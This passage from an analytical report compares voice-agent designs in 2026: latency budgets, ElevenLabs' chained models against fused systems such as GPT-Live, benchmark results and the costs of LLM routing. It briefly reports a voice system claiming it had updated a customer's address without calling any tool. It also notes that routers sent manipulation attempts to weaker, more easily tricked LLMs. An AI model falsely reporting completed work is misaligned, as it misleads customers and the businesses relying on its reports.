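| Network | 60 ms | 160 ms |
| LLM's first token | 250 ms | 600 ms |
| First audio from TTS | 110 ms | 220 ms |
| Player buffering | 80 ms | 150 ms |
| Total | about 680 ms | about 1,560 ms |

The times in the median column add up to less than a second, which supports Limebear's claim that a full cycle can be that fast. Those in the slow column add up to more, but that total probably overstates the delay, since all six stages would rarely be slow at once.

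Even the median looks optimistic in two places, the first being the LLM's 250 ms. Twilio's *A Guide to Core Latency in AI Voice Agents (Cascaded Edition)* (2025) sets a target of 375 ms and an upper limit of 750 ms for a straightforward chain. The cloud LLMs in the outside test described earlier also all took longer than 250 ms.

ElevenAgents also needs more than the first token to start speaking. LiveKit's *Benchmarks* treats the first complete sentence as the point that matters for voice. ElevenAgents starts a little sooner, after enough words and a comma. "It shipped this morning" has no comma, so the LLM presumably has to finish the sentence before speech can start, but a sentence that short takes little time.

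The other optimistic figure is the 120 ms for detecting the end of the turn. LiveKit's detector, which did best in LiveKit's own test, needed an average of 295 ms to keep false cut-offs to 10%, and 543 ms to keep them to 5%. Replacing the 120 ms in ElevenLabs' budget with 543 ms raises the total to about 1.1 seconds. Starting the LLM early could hide up to 250 ms of that, reducing it to around 850 ms. This estimate is rough because it mixes two companies' systems, but it shows how much an agent that rarely interrupts depends on starting the LLM early to stay under a second.

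These totals assume that the order record is already in the LLM's request, as in Limebear's account. If the agent has to call lookup_order, it can say "Let me check that for you" after the usual 680 ms or so while the lookup runs. A 500 ms lookup, plus 360 ms for the second LLM run and the first new audio on the same budget, would take 860 ms in total. The filler takes about a second to say, so the caller hears little or no silence, though the answer arrives later.

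In February 2026 ElevenLabs added Eleven v3 Conversational, a more expressive TTS model that carries the emotional tone of a conversation from one turn to the next. The company says Eleven v3 takes longer than Flash to generate speech because it is a larger model and uses a more detailed representation of the voice. A shop might use Flash for order updates and the expressive model for complaints.

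A fast transcript also has to be accurate to be useful. ElevenLabs reports 93.5% accuracy for Scribe v2 Realtime across 30 languages. If that figure is measured by word, the model gets about one word in fifteen wrong. Even one wrong digit in an order number can make the lookup fail or return somebody else's order.

### Speech Engine

The process described so far applies to agents that ElevenLabs hosts. In late May 2026, the company launched Speech Engine, with which the LLM runs on the customer's server while ElevenLabs still handles turn-taking (ElevenLabs, *Introducing Speech Engine*, 2026). When the user's turn ends, ElevenLabs sends the transcript and the conversation so far to that server, which streams the reply back as text.

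If the user interrupts, ElevenLabs' software cancels the LLM request on the customer's server. Customers who had built their own agents around ElevenLabs' TTS had to write the cancellation code themselves.

The customer controls the tools, retrieval and choice of LLM, but has to build those parts or already have them. The shop, for example, has to write its own order lookup and refund rules. Text also travels between ElevenLabs and the shop's server, so a distant server makes the agent slower. With Speech Engine, ElevenLabs decides when the agent speaks and the shop decides which LLM answers. The Interaction Engine combines these two jobs.

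## May to October 2026: one model or a chain of models

ElevenAgents is a cascaded system, meaning a chain of separate speech-to-text, large language and text-to-speech models. In a fused system, one model takes in audio and produces audio directly. Between May and October 2026, Thinking Machines Lab and OpenAI presented new fused systems and argued that a chain of models handles conversation badly. ElevenLabs defended its chain, and in September it launched a new model to speak the replies.

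Combining the models into one doesn't by itself fix turn-taking. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime models work directly on audio, but they normally still rely on separate voice activity detection (VAD) to find the end of a turn. A full-duplex model can do without VAD because it listens and speaks at the same time. Researchers use "full-duplex" loosely, though. *Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to five commercial systems, four of which were run with the default VAD.

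### A model with a 200 ms clock

Mira Murati and other former OpenAI researchers founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines Lab ships its first model*. On 11 May 2026 the lab previewed TML-Interaction-Small, which it calls an interaction model, meaning a single model trained from the start for continuous, real-time exchange.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Interaction Models* (2026) describes the ordinary voice systems that the new model is meant to replace. In these systems, the main model receives nothing until another component detects that the user has finished speaking. While the main model generates its reply, it again receives nothing new unless somebody interrupts it.

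TML-Interaction-Small repeatedly processes 200 ms of input and then generates 200 ms of output. The lab calls these steps micro-turns. The input can include video and text as well as sound. The output can be silence, and usually is while the user is talking. Pauses and overlapping speech stay in the sequence the model works from, so it can learn from examples when to wait and when to interrupt.

When the shop's caller pauses after "Has my order shipped yet", a chain has to classify the pause as the end of the question or a hesitation, whereas TML-Interaction-Small only has to choose its next 200 ms of output. If it starts answering and the caller adds "or is it still processing?", it receives the new words while speaking and can stop. The same design lets it translate while someone is still talking, or count push-ups on video without waiting for a spoken prompt.

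A model working at this speed has little time to reason. TML-Interaction-Small has 276 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, but uses only 12 billion of them at a time. The lab's larger models are still too slow to work this way. A second model therefore handles tool use, searches and longer reasoning in the background. It receives the whole conversation, not just a question. Meanwhile, the interaction model keeps talking, and it brings in the results at a moment that suits what the user is doing.

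Much of this is older than the preview. In *Thinking Machines and interaction models*, Goedecke points out that smaller systems such as Moshi were already full duplex. Goedecke thinks the real achievement was making the approach work with video and at about 40 times Moshi's total size.

The lab's argument against separate turn detection draws on "the bitter lesson", an essay by the AI researcher Richard Sutton. Sutton argued that general methods that improve with more computing power eventually beat methods built around human expertise. A turn detector is much less capable than the LLM behind it, so a smarter LLM doesn't improve the agent's timing. The lab reasons that if the main model handles timing itself, a bigger model should be better at conversation as well as thinking.

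The lab says it expects interaction to improve with size, but this is still a prediction because it previewed a model of only one size. It also calls the systems it wants to replace "hand-crafted", which describes a fixed silence threshold better than it describes recent turn detectors. LiveKit's audio-based detector, for example, is trained and can also improve with more data.

### What the preview's scores measured

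Thinking Machines compared its model with systems from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. These are some of the results, with "minimal" and "xhigh" referring to how much reasoning the model does before it answers:

| Test | TML-Interaction-Small | GPT-Realtime-2 (minimal) | GPT-Realtime-2 (xhigh) | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (minimal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FD-bench v1: delay before replying | 0.40 s | 1.18 s | 1.63 s | 0.57 s |
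| FD-bench v1.5: interaction quality | 77.8 | 46.8 | 47.8 | 54.3 |
| FD-bench v3: tasks completed | 68% | 52% | 58% | 48% |
| Audio MultiChallenge | 43.4% | 37.6% | 48.5% | 26.8% |

FD-bench is short for Full-Duplex-Bench, a series of tests. Version 1.5 plays recorded audio to a model and tests how it responds when the user interrupts, murmurs "mm-hm" or talks to somebody else, or when other people are speaking in the background. Version 3 tests tool use. Audio MultiChallenge gives the model a conversation of several turns and grades a single reply. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a test of memory and coherence with hesitant speech.

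The preview's clearest lead is on version 1.5, which covers the situations that micro-turns are meant to handle. Its delay was 0.78 seconds shorter than GPT-Realtime-2's but only 0.17 seconds shorter than Gemini's, and OpenAI's older GPT-Realtime-1.5 had a delay of 0.59 seconds. GPT-Realtime-2 won on Audio MultiChallenge when it reasoned for longer, but this made its replies slower.

The result on version 3 includes help from the background model. On another test, BigBench Audio, the background model raised the score from 75.7% to 96.5%. Goedecke's admittedly uncharitable reading is that adding a strong reasoning model was an easy way to get impressive scores. But users would also have the background model, so counting it is fair as long as the delay is measured with it running.

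Small gaps between scores on version 3 may not mean much. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the paper that introduced the test, reports that GPT-Realtime-1.5 completed 60% of its tasks and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live 54%. Thinking Machines got 55% and 48% for the same models. With only 100 recordings, differences in set-up or luck can apparently move a score by five or six points.

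The comparison did not include ElevenLabs or any other chain. One fused model handled timing better than several other fused models, but the results don't show whether a good chain would have done worse.

Thinking Machines was slower to turn the preview into a product. In July it released a different model, Inkling, for anyone to download and modify. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) still describes the interaction system as "previewed".

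### ElevenLabs' answer

ElevenLabs responded in May by using the phrase "interaction models" more broadly. *Interaction models for natural human AI communication* defines them as AI systems that communicate with people in real time, without the delays of turn-based chatbots. A chain of models can meet that definition. ElevenLabs said it had been building towards this category for years, and as evidence it listed products it had already shipped, including Scribe, Flash and its turn-taking software.

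The post also says ElevenAgents is optimised for "sub-100ms turnaround on internal benchmarks". That figure must cover only part of the caller's wait, which ElevenLabs' latency guide puts at about 680 ms.

Limebear made the technical case for a chain in a longer article. With a chain, ElevenLabs can improve or replace one model without rebuilding the others. It develops its own STT and TTS models, so it can also tune them to pass along more than words. For instance, Scribe can mark laughs and pauses in a transcript. Limebear adds that businesses in regulated industries get audit logs and guardrails. Limebear is less confident about the label, writing that the company is "building toward true interaction models".

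Being able to change LLMs is valuable because the best choice keeps changing. In August 2026 LiveKit published results for LLMs playing a hotel receptionist in 100 scenarios, including bookings, billing questions and callers trying to manipulate the agent. LiveKit recommended Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, which passed 82% of the scenarios, responded fastest and cost much less than comparable models. A hotel whose agent runs on a chain of models could switch to Gemma and keep the same voice.

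Chains can also work in units shorter than a whole turn. *InteractionBench* (2026) cites DuplexCascade, a research system that connects separate STT, LLM and TTS models but uses micro-turns and no VAD. ElevenLabs could therefore adopt part of Thinking Machines' design without giving up its separate models.

### GPT-Live: one model talks while another thinks

OpenAI announced GPT-Live on 8 July and made it the new voice of ChatGPT (*Introducing GPT‑Live*, 2026). The model is full duplex, and many times a second it chooses whether to talk, wait, interrupt, murmur in agreement or call a tool. When a question needs a web search or careful reasoning, GPT-Live passes it to a separate model, initially GPT-5.5, and continues the conversation.

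Much of the system's intelligence comes from that second model. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* reports that GPT-Live-1 scored 84.2% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 45.3% for ChatGPT's previous voice mode. On BrowseComp, which requires finding obscure facts online, the scores were 75.2% and 0.7%. People who held matched conversations of five to ten minutes with both systems preferred GPT-Live-1 about three-quarters of the time. At launch, OpenAI compared GPT-Live only with its own previous system, not with rivals.

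Developers couldn't use GPT-Live at first. Since 10 September they have been able to build it into their own products, including phone agents, and choose which model handles the reasoning. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) suggests a model called Luna for routine jobs such as scheduling and order updates, and GPT-6 Astra for complicated customer problems. Developers can also use models from other companies.

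This weakens one of ElevenLabs' arguments, because a business can now change its LLM while keeping a fused voice model. It still can't choose the listening and speaking parts separately, and it can't train GPT-Live further on its own data, which OpenAI's *GPT-Live 1* lists as unsupported.

OpenAI says chains add delay at each handoff and leave developers to write the code for interruptions. One customer removed 23,000 lines of code when it replaced its own chain with GPT-Live. Speak, which makes a language tutor, found that the tutor interrupted learners almost 80% less often than with earlier turn-based systems. OpenAI selected both testimonials. The point about code applies mainly to companies that build their own chains, since ElevenAgents already handles interruptions for its customers.

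Other fused systems were available by the autumn. He and colleagues tested September's Gemini 3.8 Live and October's Grok Voice 3.0 through the suppliers' public interfaces. *μ-Bench* (2026) also lists ByteDance's Seeduplex 3.0 among commercial full-duplex systems, along with several models that businesses can run on their own computers, such as PersonaPlex.

### Eleven v4: a better voice for the chain

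ElevenLabs launched Eleven v4 and a faster version, Eleven v4 Turbo, on 28 September. In *Introducing Eleven v4, our most emotive model* (2026), founders Staniszewski and Dabkowski describe a new architecture and a new way of capturing a speaker's identity. Both versions cover more than 90 languages, and a voice recorded in one language can speak the others with a native accent. Webrazzi's *ElevenLabs, 90'dan fazla dili destekleyen Eleven v4 ve v4 Turbo'yu tanıttı* (2026) reports that ten seconds of audio are enough to clone a voice.

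Users can describe the delivery they want in ordinary language or put tags such as [laughs] in the text, and the founders say v4 follows both more accurately than older models. The model also uses the context of a whole scene, so a line of dialogue sounds like a response to the line before it.

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, ranked Eleven v4 first. ElevenLabs also reports that listeners in blind head-to-head tests preferred Eleven v4 about 75% of the time, with results between 65% and 81% in individual comparisons. This is strong evidence that people like the voice, but the comparisons were between TTS models, so they don't show whether a caller would rather talk to GPT-Live or to a chain that uses Eleven v4.

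Turbo is the version for live agents, meant to give businesses both speed and expression. Staniszewski and Dabkowski report that it takes a median of about 150 ms to produce its first speech, while the other models in their comparison took between 262 and 814 ms.

The founders write that Turbo can respond faster than the average pause between two people talking. This is true only of the model's own processing time, about 100 ms. Replacing the 110 ms allowed for speech in ElevenLabs' latency budget with 150 ms gives a total of about 720 ms.

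### How the designs compare on delay

The most relevant comparison, *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026), includes ElevenAgents. Researchers at ServiceNow, a business software company, had software callers phone 12 voice agents with requests such as rebooking a flight. Each agent attempted all 213 scenarios five times. The ElevenAgents set-up combined Scribe, Gemini 3 Flash and an early version of Eleven v3 Conversational.

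An agent passed on accuracy if it made exactly the right changes to the records, kept to its instructions and the facts, and spoke details such as confirmation codes correctly. ElevenAgents passed 49% of the time, and GPT-Realtime-1.5, a fused system, passed 47% of the time. ElevenAgents passed on the caller's experience 2% of the time, compared with 57% for GPT-Realtime-1.5.

The difference came almost entirely from turn-taking. Passing required a turn-taking score of at least 0.8, and ElevenAgents averaged 0.45. The three fused systems averaged 0.82 to 0.83. When ElevenAgents had to use a tool, it took more than five seconds on average to reply.

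The 2% pass rate understates how well ElevenAgents performed, because a call could fail on timing alone. ElevenAgents scored highest of the seven chains at moving the conversation forward. The test also came before Eleven v4 Turbo, but a faster TTS model can remove only a small part of a five-second wait.

The other chains had the same problem. The chain that did best on experience passed 27% of the time on that measure, but only 21% on accuracy. The three most accurate chains were all slow when they used tools.

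A fused model isn't necessarily fast, either. Lin and colleagues tested systems on recordings of real people who hesitated, paused and corrected themselves, with tools that returned results instantly. GPT-Realtime still took 6.9 seconds on average to give the answer. Gemini Live 3.1 took 4.3 seconds but didn't respond to 22 of the 100 recordings. A chain took 10.1 seconds and always responded, but it used Whisper and GPT-4o, both old models by 2026, so a modern chain could probably do better.

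### What a transcript loses

In a chain, the LLM receives only what the STT model passes on. A caller who says "fine" cheerfully and one who says it irritably may produce the same transcript. In Limebear's example of a call about a cancelled flight, the agent recognises the customer's frustration from the words. Eleven v4 can make the agent's answer sound sympathetic, but the LLM still has to infer that sympathy is needed.

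A fused model at least receives the tone of voice. It is unclear how much this helps in customer service, because the tests of complete agents described here don't score whether the agent noticed the caller's mood.

Transcription errors are easier to measure. Bogavelli and colleagues repeated some of the calls with a French accent, and the chains' task completion fell by an average of 10 percentage points. When they added background noise as well, it fell by 19 points, while the fused systems' average stayed within 5 points of its original level. Among the chains, accuracy in transcribing names and codes correlated closely with success at the task.

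Fused systems mishear people too. Ray and colleagues found that these systems often got names and email addresses wrong even when callers spelled them out, and then couldn't verify the caller's identity. Accents lowered xAI's success rate on retail tasks by 18 points, but Google's by only one. The callers' voices were synthetic, made with Eleven v3, so the results are only a rough guide to how the systems handle real accents.

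### Using tools while the conversation moves on

In March 2026 Ray and colleagues, most of whom work at the customer-service AI company Sierra, tested three fused systems on 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks. An agent succeeded if it left the company's records in the right state and gave the caller the required information. GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks in text. The voice systems completed 31 to 51% with clear audio, and 26 to 38% with accents, noise and interruptions.

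GPT-4.1, a text model that doesn't reason before answering, scored 54%, close to the best voice result with clear audio. This suggests that much of the gap between the voice systems and GPT-5 came from weaker reasoning rather than speech. The voice systems made other mistakes, such as when one said it had updated a customer's shipping address without calling any tool.

BestHub's *First End‑to‑End Voice Agent Benchmark Shows Grok Leads* describes a later run by Artificial Analysis in which scores were still modest. A Grok voice model led with 52.1%, ahead of GPT-Realtime-2 with 39.8%. He and colleagues note that GPT-Live-1 had reached 84.7% on the English tasks of Sierra's leaderboard by the end of October. The conditions may have differed from those in March, but this is a large improvement, and it fits the idea that a voice model does better with a strong reasoning model behind it. A chain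 can use the same reasoning models, although the caller may have to wait for the answer.

Systems still fail many tasks in harder tests. In *DuplexWorld* (August 2026), no system completed more than 67.4% of the tasks in any of six simulated settings. In one setting, where events continued while the agent was talking, the best system completed 53.3%.

People also change their minds while an agent is working. In a November study, He and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Tencent gave agents five requests at once and then added one, withdrew one or asked for one result first. When the caller withdrew a request, GPT-Live left that result out only 40% of the time.

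GPT-Live was much better than the other four systems at resuming after an interruption. It returned to its unfinished report 90% of the time and left out only 3.5% of the information, while the others left out between 23% and 79%. But it was the slowest to stop talking when interrupted, taking 2.5 seconds. GPT-Live had to run in real time while the others used a simulated clock, so small timing differences between it and the others may not be meaningful.

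A system that listens continuously may also act too soon. Lin and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a flight to New York and then says "make that Boston". Searching for New York flights before the correction wastes a little computing, but booking one is a real mistake. In their tests, Grok called a tool before the speaker had finished in 41.6% of cases. *A frontend-backend architecture for tool calls in full-duplex speech models* (2026) found that a turn-based model beat the paper's own full-duplex system on some measures because the turn-based model didn't make premature tool calls.

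### Checking and paying for a call

When a chain makes a mistake, an investigator can compare the recording, the transcript and the LLM's reply. If the shop's agent looked up the wrong parcel, the comparison shows whether Scribe misheard the order number or the LLM copied it incorrectly. Bogavelli and colleagues could check the chains this way, but they had to transcribe the fused systems' speech afterwards.

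OpenAI provides transcripts and response text with GPT-Live, which are useful records. But the model works from the sound, so a correct transcript doesn't prove that the model interpreted the words correctly. Requests to the back-end model and tools are easier to inspect because they pass through software that the developer controls.

Bogavelli and colleagues also found that fused systems violated policies in a larger share of conversations than chains did, by 24.6 percentage points on average. They caution that chains abandoned more calls, which gave them fewer chances to break a rule.

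GPT-Live costs $0.05 a minute for the voice model, and OpenAI charges separately for the back-end model and tools. A five-minute call costs $0.25 before those charges. OpenAI bills for the length of the session, so a minute of silence costs as much as a minute of speech. In either design, a business can reduce the rest of the bill by using a cheaper LLM for simple requests, if it has a way to identify the requests that need a better one.

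## 11 November 2026: what the Interaction Engine does

ElevenLabs wants the Interaction Engine to choose automatically between cheap and frontier LLMs, in the same system that decides when the agent speaks. Murphy's account of the summit describes the engine in only six sentences, and the main ElevenAgents documentation doesn't mention it.

### What ElevenLabs said

Murphy's premise is that an agent doesn't need a frontier model at every step of a task. The engine "starts with the rhythm of the conversation", meaning turn-taking and interruptions. It can also pick an LLM for each part of an exchange, using a cheaper one for triage and a frontier model for more complex tasks.

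This leaves open what counts as a "part" of an exchange and how the engine judges complexity. A part might be a single turn or a longer stage, such as an identity check. The engine might judge complexity by the caller's words, the tools the job requires, or how much money is at stake. Murphy writes that the cheaper LLM keeps "token use in check", but moving triage to another LLM only makes some tokens cheaper and doesn't by itself reduce their number. Software that reads the conversation to choose an LLM may also use extra tokens.

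Murphy promises fine-tuning "in the coming months" but gives no release date for the engine. The post also doesn't include a price, a list of the LLMs the engine can choose from, or any measurement of its speed, savings or accuracy.

Murphy also doesn't explain how the new engine relates to the orchestration engine that ElevenAgents already uses. Before the summit, ElevenLabs wrote that the orchestration engine combined several models to balance "intelligence, speed, and cost". The Interaction Engine could extend that software, replace it, or run separately and give it instructions. An extension seems most likely because the orchestration engine already assembles every LLM request, but this is a guess.

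### No sign of a release in November

ElevenLabs publishes detailed release notes about once a week, and the notes for the rest of November don't mention the Interaction Engine. Releasebot's *Eleven Labs Release Notes* (2026), a dated copy of the company's notes, has entries for 16 and 17 November on request time limits, cheaper transcription and new developer tools. ElevenLabs' *Swift SDK v4*, a later set of notes, lists four LLMs added to ElevenAgents, including GPT-6.2 Astra. Customers select them from a menu or through the API, as before.

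The company's advice on choosing an LLM hasn't changed to reflect the engine either. ElevenLabs' *Models* tells customers to weigh the task's complexity, the delay and the cost, and to test candidates on typical requests. On ElevenLabs' summit page, the summary of Staniszewski's keynote describes a talk about how people and AI should work together and doesn't mention the engine.

At the end of November, customers had no documented way to turn on the engine. That doesn't mean it is far from release, since companies often leave unreleased products out of their documentation.

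The closest available product was Eleven Realtime, which ElevenLabs began rolling out on 19 October and opened to every workspace on 2 November. The customer picks one of two options, Mini or Max, and ElevenLabs manages the LLM, STT and TTS settings. Mini is the default and is faster and cheaper. Max reasons before it answers and is meant for complicated instructions or jobs that take several tool calls.

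ElevenLabs calls these "speech-to-speech models", but their settings suggest a chain of models sold as a single package. Customers who use Eleven Realtime already let ElevenLabs choose their LLM. They still choose between Mini and Max, and ElevenLabs doesn't say that either switches LLMs based on the difficulty of a request.

### What customers could already do by hand

ElevenAgents already allowed the division of labour in Murphy's example. ElevenLabs' *Introducing Agent Workflows* recommended lightweight LLMs for classifying and routing requests and more accurate ones for complex reasoning. In its example, a lightweight LLM identifies what the caller wants, then passes billing questions to one sub-agent and technical problems to another. ElevenLabs' *Workflows* explains that each sub-agent can have its own LLM, so the shop could use a frontier model for its refund sub-agent and cheaper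 models elsewhere.

Since October 2025, customers' software has also been able to override the agent's usual LLM for a whole conversation, according to ElevenLabs' *Agents Platform* (2025). A shop could use a frontier model for calls about expensive orders, for example. In November 2026, ElevenLabs added a similar override for reasoning effort. Some LLMs also have a fast tier, which responds sooner but costs more per token.

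ElevenAgents can already change LLMs mid-call, but only when an LLM fails. ElevenLabs' *LLM Cascading* describes how backup LLMs take over after an error, a timeout or an empty reply. By default, the agent waits 4 seconds for one LLM before trying the next, and customers can set the wait from 2 to 15 seconds. The default list of backups begins with Gemini 3.5 Flash. A fluent but wrong answer doesn't trigger a backup, because the system doesn't check the quality of replies.

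A customer with good engineers could send easy requests to one LLM and hard ones to another. ElevenAgents can send its LLM requests to a server that the customer runs, and that server could choose the LLM for each request. The customer would have to build and maintain the software that makes the choice.

With the Interaction Engine, ElevenLabs' software would probably choose the model during the call, so the customer wouldn't have to plan the choice in advance. In a workflow, the shop has to predict that refunds will be hard and order updates easy. Someone who asks the refund sub-agent "How long do refunds take?" then gets a frontier model for an easy question, while a caller whose parcel is marked as delivered to the wrong address may get the cheap LLM. An automatic system could judge each request separately.

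Other agent software already switches between LLMs. Elastic, a search software company, automatically sends some simple, urgent operations in its Agent Builder to a fast LLM instead of the customer's default. If the Interaction Engine is distinctive, it is probably because it combines the choice of LLM with conversational timing.

Choosing the LLM automatically would also make agents harder to test. A shop can currently test its agent with the LLM its customers will get. If the choice depends on how each turn is phrased, two similar calls could go to different LLMs, and the shop would have to test both LLMs and the switch between them. The shop may also need to rule out certain LLMs. ElevenLabs removes unsuitable LLMs from the list of backups for clients who require strict data privacy, and the Interaction Engine would presumably need to do the same.

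### How model routing works

Model routing means sending each request to one of several LLMs based on the request's difficulty or the model's cost or speed. The software that chooses the model is called a router.

The simplest router follows written rules, such as "use the frontier model for refunds over $100". Rules are cheap to run, almost instant and easy to check, so they work well when the business knows in advance what matters. They work badly for requests nobody anticipated, and a long list of rules is hard to maintain.

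Another kind of router is a classifier, a model trained to estimate whether a small LLM could handle a request. To train one, a developer can run past requests through both a small LLM and a frontier model, then mark the cases where the small LLM's answer was good enough. The classifier learns to predict those marks from the request alone. If it estimates a 70% chance that the small LLM will succeed and the business requires 80%, the request goes to the frontier model. Raising the requirement costs more but sends fewer hard requests to an LLM that can't handle them.

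The last common method is to try the small LLM first. It writes an answer, and other software checks whether that answer is good enough. If it isn't, the frontier model answers instead. The checker has more information than a classifier does, since it can look for a missing tool call or a claim that contradicts the order record. But a hard request requires two LLM runs.

The average cost of each method is easy to work out. Let s be the cost of a turn handled by the small LLM, f the cost of one handled by the frontier model, r the cost of running the router, and p the share of turns that are hard. If every choice is right, the costs per turn are:

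- with a router, r + (1 − p)s + pf
- with the small LLM first, s + pf

The second formula leaves out the cost of checking the small LLM's answer. Without that cost, a router is cheaper than trying the small LLM first if r is less than ps, because the router avoids wasted small-LLM runs on hard turns. Trying the small LLM first is cheaper than always using the frontier model if s is less than (1 − p)f.

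### The cost of a ten-turn call

Suppose a caller talks to the shop's agent for five minutes, and the agent takes ten turns. Two of those turns are hard, perhaps because the shop charged the caller twice and has to work out which payment to refund. Each turn needs one LLM request with 4,000 tokens of input, which covers the system prompt, tools, documents and conversation so far. Each reply is 80 tokens, or about 60 words.

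The frontier model here is Claude Opus 4.7, an older Claude model that ElevenAgents still offers. Softcery's *Choosing LLMs for AI Agents in 2026* lists it at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. For the small LLM, the prices used are the text prices in OpenAI's *gpt-realtime-mini*, $0.60 for input and $2.40 for output. The newer *GPT-Realtime-2.1 mini* has the same headline prices. Neither model is on ElevenAgents' list of LLMs, so these prices are only a stand-in for those of a small LLM there.

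A turn then costs about 0.26 cents with the small LLM and 2.2 cents with the frontier model. If the router is a small LLM that reads the last 500 tokens and outputs a short label, it adds about 0.03 cents.

Prompt caching greatly reduces these costs, because most of each request repeats the one before it and many suppliers charge much less for repeated input they have processed recently. OpenAI charges a tenth of its normal input price for it, and Softcery also puts the saving at about 90% for a repeated system prompt. The third column below assumes that 3,500 of the 4,000 input tokens qualify for that discount after the first request to each LLM.

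| Method | LLM cost without caching | LLM cost with caching |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model for every turn | 22.0 cents | 7.8 cents |
| Small LLM for every turn | 2.6 cents | 0.9 cents |
| Router | 6.8 cents | 3.9 cents |
| Small LLM first | 7.0 cents | 3.7 cents |

Without caching, the router saves about 15 cents compared with using the frontier model throughout. Caching alone saves 14 cents, with no risk of choosing the wrong LLM. Once caching is on, the router saves only another 4 cents.

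One reason is that each LLM has its own cache. When the call moves to the frontier model for the first hard turn, that model must process the whole conversation at full price. In this example, that one request accounts for more than half of the router's total cost with caching. On a busy phone line, other callers may keep the system prompt in both caches, which would make switching cheaper.

In the *Swift SDK v4* notes, ElevenLabs warns customers that putting the current time in a prompt hurts caching, because the text keeps changing. It now offers the conversation's start time as an alternative.

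The caller's bill also includes ElevenAgents itself. HappyRobot's *ElevenLabs Pricing in 2026* lists extra minutes at $0.08 each, with the LLM and the phone line charged separately. Dividing the $990 monthly price that ElevenLabs lists for its Business plan by the 12,375 included minutes reported by Lucido-Balestrieri of the phone software company CloudTalk gives the same rate. Five minutes therefore cost 40 cents.

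Adding that charge shrinks the percentage saving. Without caching, a router cuts the LLM bill by 69% but the combined bill by only about 25%, from 62 cents to 47. With caching, the combined bill falls from 48 cents to 44, or about 8%. A shop with 100,000 such calls a month would still save around $3,900 a month.

Routing would save more if the frontier model reasoned before each reply. With 500 tokens of reasoning per reply, billed as output, each of its turns would cost another 1.25 cents, so keeping the eight easy turns away from it would save another 10 cents. But a business could get much of that saving by turning reasoning down, and ElevenLabs already recommends starting low for live calls because reasoning delays the reply. Routing would also be more valuable with very long prompts, several tool calls per turn, more expensive frontier models, or replies that start early, since starting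 early leads to discarded requests.

ElevenLabs' customers would get most of this saving under the current pricing. The company passes on other suppliers' LLM charges without a markup, although for some Gemini and Claude models it passes on a regional rate that is 10% higher. When it cut its rates to between 8 and 10 cents a minute, ElevenLabs was still paying the LLM fees itself, according to *We cut our pricing for Conversational AI*, so a router would have saved it money directly. Whether a router would do so again depends on how the company charges for the Interaction Engine.

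### When the router gets it wrong

The formulas assume that the router always chooses correctly. Each easy turn it mistakenly sends to the frontier model costs about 2 cents at the uncached prices. Misrouting one easy turn in ten would add about 1.6 cents to the call, a minor increase.

Sending a hard turn to the small LLM can cost far more. The small LLM might refund the wrong payment, or confuse the caller so much that an employee has to sort things out. If each such failure costs the shop $5 in staff time, one extra failure in every 33 calls would cancel the 15-cent saving. With caching, the saving is smaller, and one extra failure in about 125 calls would cancel it.

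The formula for a router can include both kinds of mistake. Let a be the share of easy turns that go to the frontier model, b the share of hard turns that go to the small LLM, and m the average cost of the damage when the small LLM handles a hard turn. The cost per turn becomes:

r + (1 − p)s + pf + (1 − p)a(f − s) + pb(m − (f − s))

The term m should count only the cost of extra mistakes, since the small LLM will get some hard turns right and the frontier model would have got some wrong. For the shop, if the small LLM fails on 40% of the hard turns it receives and the frontier model would have failed on 10%, the extra failure rate is 30%, so m is $1.50. With two hard turns per call, the router could send about one hard turn in 20 to the small LLM before the mistakes cancelled the 15-cent saving. With caching, the limit would be roughly one in 75.

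These numbers are invented, but a real business could measure its own. ElevenAgents has an experiments feature that splits live calls between two versions of an agent. A shop could try a cheaper LLM on part of its traffic and compare how often callers needed a person. Since expensive failures may be rare, the shop would need many calls to detect a difference of one call in a hundred.

### What routing experiments have found

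Research shows that routing can save a lot of money, but the amount depends heavily on the questions. Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, in *RouteLLM* (2024), trained routers to choose between GPT-4 and Mixtral 8x7B, a much cheaper LLM. While keeping 95% of GPT-4's performance, the routers cut costs by more than 85% on MT Bench, a set of chat questions. The saving was 45% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 35% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

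*Beyond GPT-5* (2025) tested a router that groups similar questions and sends each new question to an LLM chosen for its cost and its performance on that question's group. Across six benchmarks and eight LLMs, the router matched the accuracy of the best single model, GPT-5 with medium reasoning, at 27% lower cost. With a different setting, it saved 63% but kept only about 90% of GPT-5's performance. That setting would be a bad choice for the shop, because a $5 failure costs about 250 times as much as the router saves on one turn.

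When cost was given less weight, the same router beat GPT-5's average accuracy by 7%. LLMs have different strengths, so a router can sometimes improve answers as well as save money. Murphy's example of a cheap LLM and a frontier model doesn't cover this use, but an engine with access to the many LLMs in ElevenAgents could in principle send each kind of request to the one that handles it best.

More complicated routers aren't necessarily better. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) compared ten routing methods using more than 400,000 results from 33 LLMs on 21 datasets. Many of the methods performed about equally well, and several recent ones, including commercial routers, didn't reliably beat a simple baseline. The methods also fell far short of a perfect router, often because they didn't choose one of the few LLMs that could answer a particular question. ElevenLabs would therefore need to show that its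 engine does better than a few sensible rules in a workflow.

Some routers also learn shortcuts. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025) found that routers trained on people's preferences often chose an LLM based on the topic of a request. They frequently sent coding and maths questions to the strongest LLM, even when the questions were easy, and sent attempts to trick an LLM into breaking its rules to weaker ones. On a shop's phone line, such a router could send a caller who is trying to get an undeserved refund to the LLM that is easiest to trick.

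These experiments mostly use written questions that make sense on their own. Routing a phone call is harder because the router has very little time and a caller's words often depend on what was said earlier.

### Routing during a live call

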